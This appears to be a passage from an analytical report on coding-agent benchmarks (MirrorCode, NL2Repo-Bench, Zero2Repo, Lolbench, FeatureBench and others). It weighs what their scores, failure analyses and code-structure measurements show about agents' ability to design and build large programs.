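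On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. That run would exceed the current leaderboard's seven-day limit. The leaderboard also differs from the original paper by leaving out the ten smallest programs, using only two languages for each of the others (generally Go and Ada, a language with far less public code), and giving most tasks ten times as many tokens. Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

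The 56 per cent for Opus 4.7 comes from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced the benchmark in June. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have reached only about 30 per cent and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 466* that the hardest tasks were still beyond every model in late July. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

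### How far the rise refutes the claim of inability

These results show that agents can build a whole program from a description of its behaviour. The agents received no list of files or internal interfaces, and at least one of the working programs they produced had more than 40 commands. The ProgramBench score of zero understated what agents could do. Opus 4.7 scored 0 per cent there and 56 per cent on MirrorCode within about two months. Its ProgramBench runs cost an average of 3.81 dollars per task, less than a sixtieth of the cost of rebuilding gotree. The two benchmarks also differed in their programs, visible tests and languages, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra spending contributed.

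All-or-nothing scoring can turn gradual progress into a sudden jump, as the earlier arithmetic showed, so the estimated rise on MirrorCode from about 30 to 56 per cent in a year could have happened without any new ability. It is also unclear from the rise whether the models got better at design or just made fewer mistakes. On ProgramBench, all models did better on the small tools, so they are likely to complete those first, and the number of solved tasks could rise a long way before it included FFmpeg.

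A reader of Epoch AI's announcement objected that the programs in MirrorCode have little architecture to get right, because most of them are collections of standard functions that an agent can write one at a time from the many examples in its training data. The objection is somewhat convincing for a toolkit like gotree, where an agent can add commands more or less separately once they share a way of storing the data. It is less convincing for an interpreter, in which the parser, the representation of the program and the part that runs it must fit together. Epoch AI points out that without the source code an agent cannot translate a program piece by piece and has to devise a structure for the whole, though the tests only show that the structure was good enough to produce the right output once.

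### Whether the models remember the programs

The original programs are all open source, so the models have probably seen much of their code in training. A model might reproduce a program from memory or translate remembered code into another language. Either way, a high score would exaggerate its ability to design something new.

To test whether the models were reproducing remembered code, Yang and colleagues forbade them to use the original program's language. If the models had mainly been doing this, all their scores should have dropped. The scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did drop noticeably, but those of all three GPT models rose by 4.2 per cent, and the rest barely changed. The rule pushed models towards Python, whose share of the solutions rose from 36 to 51 per cent, and some models may have been better at Python than at the language they would otherwise have picked. The Opus scores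 may have dropped because the models could no longer use remembered code, or because they had to work in a language that suited the task less well. Even without the rule, the models had used the original's language in only half of their runs, so word-for-word recall could not explain all of their results.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but does not rule out that it contributed. It expects the same abilities to carry over to code the models have never seen.

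None of this rules out a looser kind of memory. A model trained on many texts about databases can use the general pattern of a parser, a storage layer and a query planner, even if it cannot reproduce any of SQLite's code. Human engineers rely on the same sort of knowledge, so using it is hardly cheating, but it makes a familiar type of program a weak test of whether an agent can work out an architecture from an unfamiliar goal. The agents do not seem to have copied the originals' layout, since ProgramBench solutions that passed three-quarters of their tests had a median of 3 code files, compared with 15 in the originals. Programs that first appeared after a model's training ended would be a better test, provided they did not closely resemble older ones.

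### How rare an exact oracle is

Outside benchmarks, few projects start with a finished program that developers can run to see the correct behaviour for any input. Most that do are replacements, such as a company moving an old system to a new language. Even then, the company usually has the old source code and often wants some of the behaviour to change. A new product has no finished version to run. A customer can answer some questions about what it should do, but not thousands, and the answers may conflict.

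The existing program serves as an oracle, which helps an agent in two ways. It defines what the software should do, and working that out is a large part of ordinary projects. It also lets the agent check each small piece of behaviour by comparing outputs, so the agent can make steady progress with only a vague idea of the whole. An agent that does well under these conditions may do worse when it has to judge for itself whether a feature is right.

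In another respect the tests are stricter than ordinary work. MirrorCode requires identical output, including the wording of error messages, and the copy must reproduce any bug in the original that the tests cover. A customer would usually accept a clearer message and prefer the bug fixed. A programmer might even have to complicate a clean design to reproduce a quirk of the original. ProgramBench, however, does not measure speed or memory use, so a copy could pass every test and still be too slow to use.

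These differences have opposing effects, and neither benchmark measures how large they are. A rebuilding score is therefore an uncertain guide to how well the same agent would build from a written description, with no original program to run when the description omits a case.

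## Tests that start from a written specification and an empty directory

Most new software begins with a written description. Several benchmarks reproduce this by giving an agent a document and an empty directory, with no original program to run. The agent has to design any architecture the document doesn't specify. In the largest of these benchmarks, the document specifies most of the architecture.

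### How much structure the documents contain

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) has agents rebuild 104 open-source Python libraries from documents averaging about 18,800 tokens. According to the guidelines for the people who wrote them, each document contains the original library's complete directory layout, apart from the tests, so that the model can "reconstruct the same structure". It also describes every class and function, with its inputs and outputs, and shows how to import them. Although the paper describes the task as designing a library from nothing, without scaffolding or function signatures, the documents already divide the system into parts and define most of the interfaces between them. The agent still has to write all the code.

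Zero2Repo, the source of the TOML task described earlier, leaves much more of the design to the agent. Yang, Shi and colleagues give the agent a requirements document and an interface contract that covers only what a user of the software can see, such as package names, functions, commands and error types. They also rewrote the original projects' tests to remove any dependence on internal helper functions or the layout of the source code.

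Two other benchmarks date from February 2026. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents implement published standards, such as those for HTML and JavaScript, behind a fixed set of public functions and types. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 programming problems from a platform for computer science students. Judging by how its average scores combine, 15 of them came with part of the code and only five started from nothing.

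| Benchmark | Tasks | Structure fixed in advance | What the agent learns about the scoring tests |
|---|---:|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | Files, classes and functions | Nothing |
| Zero2Repo | 17 | Public functions and commands | Nothing |
| SWE-AGI | 22 | Public functions and types | Sees 10 per cent of them; gets pass or fail after each submission |
| ProjDevBench | 20 | Part of the code in most tasks | Gets the type of failure after each submission |

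### NL2Repo-Bench: from 40 to 75 per cent

NL2Repo-Bench scores a library by the share of the original tests it passes. In December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code had the highest average score, 40.2 per cent, although the paper's abstract puts the strongest agents below 40. No agent completed more than five of the 104 libraries. The top agent's average fell from 51.8 per cent on libraries of up to 1,500 lines to 25.1 per cent on those of 4,000 or more.

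Ding and colleagues blame the agents' failures on early stopping, poor planning and a loss of global coherence, where parts of the code no longer fit together. Their evidence for early stopping is strong. In 84.5 per cent of tasks, GPT-5 never declared the work finished, typically because it paused to ask for guidance and there was no user to reply. A thinking version of Qwen3 declared success within 100 rounds on 49 per cent of tasks and never finished another 46 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped that early and left only 1.9 per cent of tasks unfinished. GPT-5's average of 21.7 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how well it could have designed or written the libraries if someone had told it to carry on.

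The evidence for poor planning is weaker. Models that used a planning tool more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71, but stronger models may both plan more and write better code. GPT-5 devoted the largest share of its tool calls to planning but came sixth of the nine models compared. Ding and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained little when they raised its limit beyond 200 rounds, and concluded that the main weaknesses were in reasoning, architectural planning and consistency between files. But the model stopped by itself after 182 rounds on average, so a higher limit made no difference to most runs. On ProgramBench, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially when Anthropic had it do more work on its own code.

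Many failures also had more mundane causes than a loss of coherence. A significant portion came from import errors, for example when the agent left out the file that marks a folder as a Python package.

In another experiment, the agent could see all the tests while it worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 40.2 to 59.4 per cent, and the number of libraries it completed rose from 3 to 18. The documents already supplied the layout, so the tests mostly added exact details of behaviour and a way to find mistakes. But the average on the largest libraries rose only to 35.6 per cent, so missing details cannot explain all the failures.

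These agents were given a file layout and still failed most of the tests, so the lack of one cannot have been their main problem. This counts against the simplest version of the planning explanation. Ding and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the layout, so how much it helped is unknown.

Scores have risen sharply since 2025, when the best agent failed three-fifths of the tests. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passes 75.3 per cent of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol 56.8. It also reports 46.4 per cent for a small open model trained on similar tasks, which is above the best score of December 2025. NVIDIA's page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists that model at 54.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.7.

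The comparison is approximate. The November paper does not specify how it obtained the scores of other developers' models, and neither source reports how many libraries each model completed. The libraries are also public, so newer models may have seen more of their code in training. Even so, a rise of 35 points in less than a year is hard to reconcile with the paper's original view that long projects are a fundamental limitation of coding agents.

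### One Zero2Repo task from start to finish

The TOML task is based on tomli, an existing Python library, which Yang, Shi and colleagues renamed Tomlparse to remove an obvious clue to its origin. Language models read tomli's code, documentation and tests, and drafted a requirements document that describes the normal behaviour, boundary cases and errors for each feature, such as the optional converter for decimal numbers. The interface contract adds further rules. For example, if a caller passes raw bytes instead of text, the function must fail with a `TypeError`, not the library's own error for invalid TOML.

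Before releasing the task, the team checked that an adapted version of tomli passed the whole hidden test suite and that deliberately broken versions failed. In each round of checks, a coding agent also attempted the task, and reviewers used its attempt to look for behaviour that the tests required but the documents did not mention. The TOML task needed three rounds.

The agent starts in an empty folder, with Python and the necessary packages already installed. Its instructions tell it to read both documents in full and encourage it to write its own tests and keep fixing the problems they reveal. It has two hours and no limit on the number of steps. It cannot reach code-hosting sites or install the original library. When the agent considers the work complete, it must write a one-line file in a set location. The instructions warn that ending the session without this file does not count as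 submitting.

The evaluation program scans the submission for any use of the original library, copies the folder into a fresh container with no network connection, adds the 302 hidden tests and runs them. It doesn't install missing components or repair anything, and scoring is all-or-nothing.

In October 2026, Yang, Shi and colleagues reported results for 18 configurations, each a model paired with a harness. GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved the most tasks, 15 of 17, and averaged about 15 minutes and less than five dollars per task. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, solved 14, and the two weakest configurations solved one each. Fourteen configurations solved the TOML task, but none solved the navigation filter, a C library that estimates a vehicle's position and movement from sensor readings.

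### Near misses and unfinished runs

The 18 configurations made one scored attempt at each task, or 306 in all:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---:|
| Passed every hidden test | 134 |
| Failed, but passed at least 90 per cent | 95 |
| Failed and passed less than 90 per cent | 26 |
| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Ended without submitting | 19 |
| Reached a token limit, or the tests were interrupted | 4 |

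Of the 172 unsuccessful runs, 121 received a full set of test results, and 95 of those were near misses. In 23 of them, the agent passed at least 99 per cent of the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode failed one task by a single test out of 388.

The reliability explanation predicts this pattern. An agent that passes 90 per cent of several hundred tests must have built a program whose parts work together for most purposes, so a near miss looks like a nearly complete program in which the agent overlooked a few rules.

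The errors were not independent, however. GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed only 14 of 5,791 hidden tests across the 17 tasks. If those failures had been scattered at random, about nine tasks would have had at least one. Only two did, because 12 of the failures were in the navigation filter. A single misunderstood rule probably caused several of those 12, although Yang, Shi and colleagues have not traced individual failures to their causes.

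Different models may also overlook the same rule. On a library that reads and writes YAML, another configuration format, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in both its harnesses each failed two of 507 tests. If these were the same two tests, the agents probably overlooked the same rule. Three other configurations passed every test, so the task was feasible.

Some of the worst results also look less like a lack of design ability when compared with another run of the same model. GPT-6 Sol passed only 30 per cent of the tests in Codex, but 96 per cent in OpenCode, for a tool that manages large files in Git, which developers use to track changes to their code. The model could evidently produce a workable design for the tool, so either it produced a much worse one in Codex or a single serious fault disabled much of the program.

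An agent that overlooks one rule in a hundred would still submit its program, so a small error rate does not explain the 51 runs without a complete result. Some runs were too slow. Qwen3.8 Max passed every test on the six tasks it submitted, but it reached the time limit on ten others. It averaged an hour and 44 minutes per task, so its score of 6 out of 17 depends heavily on the speed of the model and the service that runs it.

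The 19 runs that ended without a submission are harder to explain. The agent may have forgotten the final file, given up or wrongly assumed that it had finished. All 19 came from four of the weaker configurations, and ten of the 18 configurations had no unfinished runs. Better time management could have saved some of the unfinished runs. That is arguably a kind of planning, but it has little to do with how an agent divides a system into parts.

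### Differences between harnesses

Yang, Shi and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses each. The numbers of tasks solved were:

| Model | Developer's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 (Codex) | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 (Claude Code) | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 (Claude Code) | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 (Codex) | 6 |

A gap of three tasks out of 17 is large, but it does not show that one harness is better. Each figure comes from a single run per task, and the same model in the same harness might solve a different number if run again. Also, Opus 5.5 did better in OpenCode, while Sonnet 5.5 did better in Claude Code. A controlled comparison would repeat every task many times in both harnesses, record the software versions, and keep everything else the same.

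All-or-nothing scoring makes these gaps look bigger. GPT-6 Astra missed four tasks in OpenCode that it had solved in Codex, but it failed only about 15 tests across all four. On NL2Repo-Bench, which averages the share of tests passed, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores in three harnesses were within about one point of each other. The choice of harness may therefore have little effect on building most of a program but still determine whether the agent catches the last few errors.

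### An unfamiliar language and larger standards

SWE-AGI uses MoonBit, a young programming language with little public code, so an agent is unlikely to have memorized a finished MoonBit program. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks, including five of the eight hardest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15, and Opus 4.5 solved 10. These agents could evidently do more than reproduce memorized code, although they may have adapted designs they knew from other languages.

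Zhang and colleagues' detailed results only partly support their suggestion that the last few edge cases often separate success from failure. Of the 27 failures by the four models that attempted every task, only 10 were near misses, a much smaller proportion than in Zero2Repo. GPT-5.3-Codex stopped after 45 minutes on the task based on JavaScript's official standard and passed 17.5 per cent of the tests. Its predecessor worked on the same task for 42 hours, wrote more than 33,000 lines and passed 97.7 per cent. For that standard, at least, a low score did not mean that the task was beyond models of this generation.

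Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly 17,000 lines of code for the Python task but passed none of the 653 tests, while the older Opus 4.5 passed 61 per cent. A single blocking error or a bad design could explain the failure.

On the hardest tasks, between 41 and 65 per cent of the agents' recorded actions were reading or searching existing code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that understanding a growing program, more than writing it, is the main bottleneck. The figures don't show whether more reading would have prevented the failures. They do suggest that architecture could affect reliability, because an agent has less to reread when each part of a program can be understood separately.

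### Reviewing the code as well as running it

ProjDevBench adds a review of the code, which counts for 20 per cent of the score. A program checks for explicit violations, such as forbidden libraries, while a language model looks for subtler ones and rates readability and organisation. The model agreed with human reviewers on 85 per cent of yes-or-no judgements about the rules. The review mainly checks whether the agent followed instructions, so it is a limited test of architecture. It did find faults that running the program would miss. For example, some agents saved their work locally and never sent it to the shared repository.

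The time limits on the tests give more evidence about design. One problem asked for a programming contest scoreboard that reveals hidden results one at a time. Agents sorted all the teams again after every reveal, which takes time proportional to *K* × *N* log *N* for *K* reveals and *N* teams. A data structure that keeps the teams in order and moves only the affected one needs time proportional to *K* log *N*. With 10,000 teams, the difference is a factor of about 10,000. The slow version gives correct answers, so it would have passed without a time limit.

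Other faults were omissions. In a train-ticket system, every agent left out seat management. In a bookshop program, agents matched parts of words, so a search for "math" also found "mathematics".

Codex with GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 77.85 out of 100. Its score for running the programs fell from 79 on problems that came with some code to 69 on those that started from nothing. Lu and colleagues report that 27 per cent of all submissions were accepted, but agents could submit up to 18 solutions to each problem, so this is not the share of problems they solved. The results are weak evidence about current agents because the models are older and there were few problems.

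### Small libraries, famous projects and fixed interfaces

Most of the programs in these tests are small. In NL2Repo-Bench, 72 of the 104 original programs have fewer than 4,000 lines of code, and a typical SWE-AGI task needs between 1,000 and 10,000. Many are libraries or command-line tools that one person could understand completely. Business software usually has user accounts, a database, web pages and rules that vary between customers. In SWE-Marathon-Ext, a study by Mercor, agents build 12 business applications from product specifications. This is closer to the work that many companies want from agents, but Mercor supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the market for such tests.

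Many of the original projects are also famous. Yang, Shi and colleagues deliberately took Zero2Repo's first 11 tasks from established projects that models have very likely seen in training. Agents solved these tasks in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the other six. Remembering the original code may have contributed to the gap, but the six also include the only tasks in C and Zig, which could be harder for other reasons. The gap almost disappears for the strongest configuration, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, which solved 10 of the first 11 tasks and five of the other six.

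The hidden tests rely on fixed interfaces, which also leaves the agent less to design. For a library, a large part of the design is choosing the public functions and deciding what passes between them. Zero2Repo's contracts leave the inside of the program open, but even they can hint at how the original developers divided it.

Finally, all four teams had working solutions or established standards to draw on when they wrote or adapted their specifications. The NL2Repo-Bench team also had a senior engineer study agents' failures and fix any caused by an ambiguous specification. A customer's first description of a new product is rarely prepared this way.

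## Tests that start from a design proposal for a large existing system

Programmers often have to add something new to an existing system. Most of the architecture is already there, and the hard part is fitting a new design into it. Lolbench, the benchmark that includes PEP 617, has 100 tasks of this kind. In September 2026, Peng and colleagues reported that the best agents solved 14 of them.

### How a proposal becomes a task

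Many large open-source projects discuss major changes in proposals like PEP 617 before accepting code for them. Lolbench's proposals come from 29 systems, including CPython, OpenJDK (an open-source version of Java) and Kubernetes, which manages programs running on many computers.

Peng and colleagues kept a proposal only if developers had later implemented it in a single pull request, a set of changes that a project reviews and accepts together. The system had to have at least 50,000 lines of code, and the pull request had to change at least 1,000 lines in at least ten files and include tests of the new behaviour. The team then matched each section of the proposal with the code that implemented it. They used automatic rules and language models to check the matches, and experts made the final selection.

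The systems average 2.4 million lines of code. The average reference solution, which is the change the project's developers made, affects about 5,500 lines in 65 files. A few very large changes raise these averages, and the medians are about 2,800 lines and 39 files. CPython, OpenJDK and Apache Flink, a data-processing system, supply 45 of the 100 tasks, so the results depend heavily on those three projects.

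The proposals average about 5,000 words, but on average they mention only 7.3 per cent of the classes involved in the reference solution. (A class is a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it.) For a change involving 40 classes, a proposal would name about three, and the agent would have to find or create the rest.

The agents worked without internet access, but they may have remembered some of the solutions. The code for PEP 617 has been public since 2020, so current models have very probably seen it in training. The agents might do worse on a company's private system of the same size.

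### Tests that leave the design open

Each task has two kinds of test. New-behaviour tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference solution is in place. Regression tests pass before and after, and check that the agent has not broken existing behaviour. An agent solves a task only if it passes every test.

The new-behaviour tests use only the system's public interfaces, so an agent can structure the internals differently from the original developers. For example, a test of the new Python parser can run a program and check the result, but it can't call a helper function inside the parser.

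The projects had too few tests of this sort. To show this, Peng and colleagues created 1,688 faulty solutions. For each one, they altered one requirement in a proposal, such as a default value, and had a language model change the reference solution to match. The original 1,480 tests caught 61 per cent of the faulty solutions. They then used coding agents to write 754 more tests, which raised the figure to 96 per cent.

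Even public interfaces have names that an agent can't always guess. PEP 617 calls for an environment variable, a setting outside the program, to switch between the old and new parsers, but does not name it. In the implementation, which van Rossum and Nikolaou co-authored, the variable is `PYTHONOLDPARSER`. Peng and colleagues rejected generated tests that used new names from the code unless the proposal mentioned those names. Besides the folder and function names mentioned earlier, their version of PEP 617 adds a field, `sys.flags.use_peg`, that is missing from the published text.

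Some of Lolbench's tests may still be unfair, because developers often settle details in discussions that the agents did not receive. *SWE-Bench ProMax* cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of mostly bug fixes. The audit found flawed tests in nearly 60 per cent of the tasks that remained unsolved. If Lolbench has similar faults, its scores understate what agents can do.

### Results in September 2026

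Peng and colleagues tested six models in five harnesses. Two combinations were unavailable, which left 28 configurations. Each made one attempt at each task, with a six-hour limit.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best results overall, solving 14 per cent of the tasks, completing 26.3 per cent of the proposal sections and passing 52.7 per cent of the new-behaviour tests. The median configuration solved only 2 per cent of the tasks. Strict scoring of whole tasks cannot be the main reason for the low scores on Lolbench, because even the best configuration left nearly three-quarters of the sections incomplete. In Zero2Repo, by contrast, where agents built small programs from scratch, most failed submissions with full test results were near misses.

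The same configuration failed 27 per cent of the regression tests. A single error that stops a system from building makes all its tests fail, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that the configuration damaged a quarter of each system's features.

Opus 5 also solved 14 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, but it took three times as long as in Claude Code and cost $43.60 per task instead of $15.30. It generated five times as many tokens, yet passed fewer of the new-behaviour tests. Much longer attempts were therefore not enough to solve more tasks, although the two harnesses differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a larger budget. The time limit did not hold Opus 5 back in Claude Code, where it averaged 58 minutes per task.

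Results also varied widely between programming languages. Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 32 per cent of the Python tasks, and eight of its 14 successes were in Python. On Java tasks, the 28 configurations passed an average of only 6 per cent of the new-behaviour tests, compared with 48.5 per cent on tasks in C and C++. Differences between the projects may matter more than unfamiliarity with Java, which is an unlikely cause because plenty of Java code is public.

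### Why planning receives little of the blame

Peng and colleagues also analysed the logs of failed attempts, using fixed rules to compare what the agent had read and changed with the reference solution. If the agent had edited only some of the reference's files, the attempt counted as a localisation failure, meaning that the agent had not found all the places that needed changing. If it had edited all of them, the attempt counted as an incorrect edit.

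A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether the agent had understood the proposal and chosen a workable approach. It was not given the reference solution or told whether the attempt had succeeded, and it had to cite particular steps in the log as evidence.

Many attempts had several faults, so the team divided the blame for each failed task among them. High-confidence findings had a weight of 1 and medium-confidence findings a weight of 0.6. A task with a high-confidence localisation failure and a medium-confidence planning failure would therefore count as 0.625 of a localisation failure and 0.375 of a planning failure. The totals, converted to percentages, were:

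| Type of failure | All 28 configurations | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Localisation: missed some of the relevant code | 33% | 31% |
| Editing: changed relevant code wrongly or left out a change | 27% | 23% |
| Verification: did not test the work, or edited it after the last test | 15% | 17% |
| Repair: repeated failed fixes or did not recheck them | 12% | 12% |
| Understanding: misjudged the scope or missed a requirement | 6% | 9% |
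| Planning: chose or drifted into an inadequate approach | 6% | 8% |
| Tool use | Less than 1% | 0% |

The large share of failures attributed to localisation partly reflects the method. When a reference solution changes 65 files, almost any failed attempt will miss some of them, and an agent with a sound but different design may not need to change the same files. The analysis covers only failed attempts, so it does not show how often successful ones also left some of those files unchanged, and it cannot establish that missing a file caused an attempt to fail.

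The share of failures attributed to planning is probably too low. Peng and colleagues told the judge to be conservative and to find no fault if the agent's plan looked adequate. Some models also don't show their reasoning, which leaves the judge less evidence. Opus 5 solved 14 tasks in each of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but the judge attributed the equivalent of 6.2 failed tasks to planning in Claude Code and only 0.6 in mini-SWE-agent. This tenfold difference may be due more to what the logs contain than to how well the model planned.

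The rules also count some planning failures as localisation failures. An important part of top-down planning is working out which parts of a system a new design affects. An agent that replaces a parser without checking what else depends on the old one will miss files, which the rules count as a localisation failure. The small share of failures classed as planning failures is therefore weak evidence against the planning explanation.

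### Finding the code and knowing what to change

The agents missed files even though they spent 60 per cent of their turns locating relevant code while producing a first solution. Depending on the configuration, they opened between 46 and 86 per cent of the existing files that the reference solution changed, but edited only 37 to 65 per cent. They evidently read some of these files without changing them, either because they did not see the need or because their own design did not require it.

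When agents did edit existing files, they mostly chose the right ones. In all but one configuration, 65 to 80 per cent of the files they changed were also in the reference solution. Their changes were typically incomplete but in roughly the right area.

The original developers often had an advantage over agents. The three people who wrote PEP 617 also wrote its implementation, so they already had what Naur called the theory of the program. An agent has to reconstruct this understanding from millions of lines of code in a session that typically lasts an hour or two.

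Better search tools can help, but perhaps less than the failure analysis suggests. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without an index of the codebase's structure. The index raised the agent's localisation score from 44.3 to 84.5, but the share of tasks it solved rose only from 41.9 to 50.4 per cent, because the agent often found the right place and still did not solve the problem. The tasks came from SWE-PolyBench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Those in SWE-bench Pro typically need far smaller changes than Lolbench's, and an index might matter more when a change affects 65 files.

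### Adding a file tree and an interface specification

In their most informative experiment, Peng and colleagues added two things to every proposal: a file tree and a specification of the programming interfaces, both taken from the reference solution. NL2Repo-Bench's documents contain the same kinds of information. Three configurations attempted all 100 tasks again:

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Proposal sections completed | New-behaviour tests passed | Regression tests passed |
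|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% → 34% | 26.3% → 42.9% | 52.7% → 72.7% | 73.0% → 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% → 25% | 13.6% → 32.8% | 28.6% → 56.2% | 76.0% → 85.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% → 17% | 4.0% → 17.7% | 18.3% → 31.6% | 73.6% → 69.4% |

The gains are too large to be chance, since the smallest is 16 percentage points and the standard error of each score, with 100 tasks, is at most about five. With the additions, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved about as many tasks as Opus 5 did without them, and it cost less than a dollar per task.

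The planning explanation predicts a large gain from a supplied plan. The file tree and interfaces contain design decisions that the agent would otherwise have to make, such as how to divide the new code and what its parts should pass to each other. But, as with any supplied plan, some of the gain may come from the locations and exact names it reveals. The list of files also shows how much work there is, so an agent is less likely to stop after implementing part of the proposal.

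The experiment does not separate these effects. A further test could do so by giving some agents only the list of existing files to change, and others only the interfaces between the new parts. Peng and colleagues also report only the scores, time and cost of the new runs, not whether agents changed more of the right files. Opus 5 took about as many turns with the additions as without them, so a reduced need to search is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

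DeepSeek V4 Flash took about 55 more turns per task and passed slightly fewer regression tests. One possible explanation is that a better plan gave a less reliable model more work, so it attempted more of each change and broke more existing code.

Most of the failures remained even when the agents knew the layout and interfaces of a working solution. With this information, Opus 5 failed 66 tasks, down from 86, a reduction of 23 per cent. Failures fell by 23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

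These remaining failures fit the reliability explanation but do not prove it. The average reference solution changes 196 functions, and by the earlier arithmetic an agent with a 99.5 per cent chance of getting each one right would complete the whole change only about 37 per cent of the time. But some of the 66 failures could still be failures of planning, because a file tree and a list of interfaces are not a complete plan. They leave out the reasons for the design, how its parts should work together over time and the order in which to build them.

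With the additions, Opus 5 passed 72.7 per cent of the new-behaviour tests, close to its 75.3 per cent on NL2Repo-Bench, where it builds small libraries from scratch. The two results come from different tests, averaged in different ways, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it is consistent with the idea that much of the extra difficulty of a very large system is working out what to change.

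Outside an experiment, nobody has a finished solution to copy such guidance from, so methods that give agents specifications, such as *CodeSpec* (2026), have to get them another way.

### FeatureBench: more detailed instructions

In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested agents on adding features, but gave them the interfaces from the start. To create a task, they ran a Python project's tests and recorded which functions each test used. They then removed the functions that only one feature needed and asked an agent to put the feature back. In a harder version, the agent had to build the feature without the surrounding code.

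The instructions for the standard tasks average about 4,800 words, almost as long as Lolbench's proposals. But they specify the name, inputs and outputs of each required function, and where the tests will import it from. The changes are also smaller, averaging 790 lines in about 16 files.

Even with detailed interfaces, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved only 11.0 per cent of the 200 tasks in early 2026, and GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex solved 12.5 per cent. Opus 4.5 had solved 74.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

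Many of Opus 4.5's errors were basic. The most common was Python's `NameError`, which occurs when code uses an undefined name. Zhou and colleagues also found that the model often guessed what a component in another file contained instead of opening the file. These errors look more like careless coding than bad architecture, and an agent could have found many of them by running its code.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the instructions on a smaller set of 30 tasks. Without the interface details, GPT-5.1-Codex solved five tasks instead of six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved one instead of three. The researchers call this a marked decline, but with so few tasks, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance. Showing the agents the tests had a much larger effect, with GPT-5.1-Codex solving 19 tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solving 18.

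Visible tests also reveal exact requirements, so some of this gain may not come from finding errors. Even so, having no way to check their work seems to have hindered these two models much more than having no interface description.

### Later results and newer models

FeatureBench scores have risen since the paper appeared. In May 2026, LiberCoders' *FeatureBench Pipeline* (2026), the project's software page, listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 46.7 per cent on the smaller set, compared with 20 per cent for Opus 4.5 in the same harness. The number of completed tasks more than doubled, from six to 14, while the average share of tests passed rose more moderately, from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent. The 46.7 per cent is not comparable with the 11.0 per cent on the full set, because every model that attempted both sets scored higher on the smaller one.

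Lolbench's 14 per cent is probably out of date too. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best results on Zero2Repo in October. Their Lolbench scores are unknown, and their success with small new programs is a poor guide to how well they can change systems of millions of lines.

Other recent results confirm that the scope of a change matters a great deal. *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark from October that groups tasks by scope, ran 12 models in Claude Code. On average, they solved 55.2 per cent of the easy tasks, 20.4 per cent of the medium tasks and 7.4 per cent of the hard tasks. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.8, is older than Opus 5, so these scores do not represent the newest models either.

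Giving the models four attempts at each hard task raised their average success rate only to 10.2 per cent. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, four attempts would have solved about a quarter of the tasks. The models mostly failed the same tasks again, so small random errors are unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

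## How agents organise code and how it holds up when requirements change

Nearly all the scores so far come from running the software, which reveals little about its design, as Parnas's example showed. Some researchers have therefore measured the code itself, and others have had agents extend a program as its requirements change.

### The shape of agents' programs

Yang and colleagues compared the 207 ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75 per cent of their tests with the original programs. The median solution had 1,173 lines of code and 3 files, against 3,068 lines and 15 files in the originals. Two-thirds of the solutions had a shallower folder tree than the original, with a median depth of one level against two.

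The agents also wrote far fewer functions. The originals differ from row to row because each model reached 75 per cent on different tasks:

| Model | Median number of functions: original | Agent | Average lines per function: original | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

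Yang and colleagues also traced how each program grew. The largest single edit typically produced at least 96 per cent of the final code for GPT 5.4, 67 for Opus 4.7, 53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44 for Sonnet 4.6. In 39.5 per cent of its runs, GPT 5.4 never modified an existing file. It may have worked out a design in its reasoning before writing any code, but it evidently did little to revise its design after seeing the program run.

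The agents' code is shorter partly for reasons unrelated to design. Agents often chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than the C, Go and Rust of the originals. A solution that fails up to a quarter of its tests may also lack some features.

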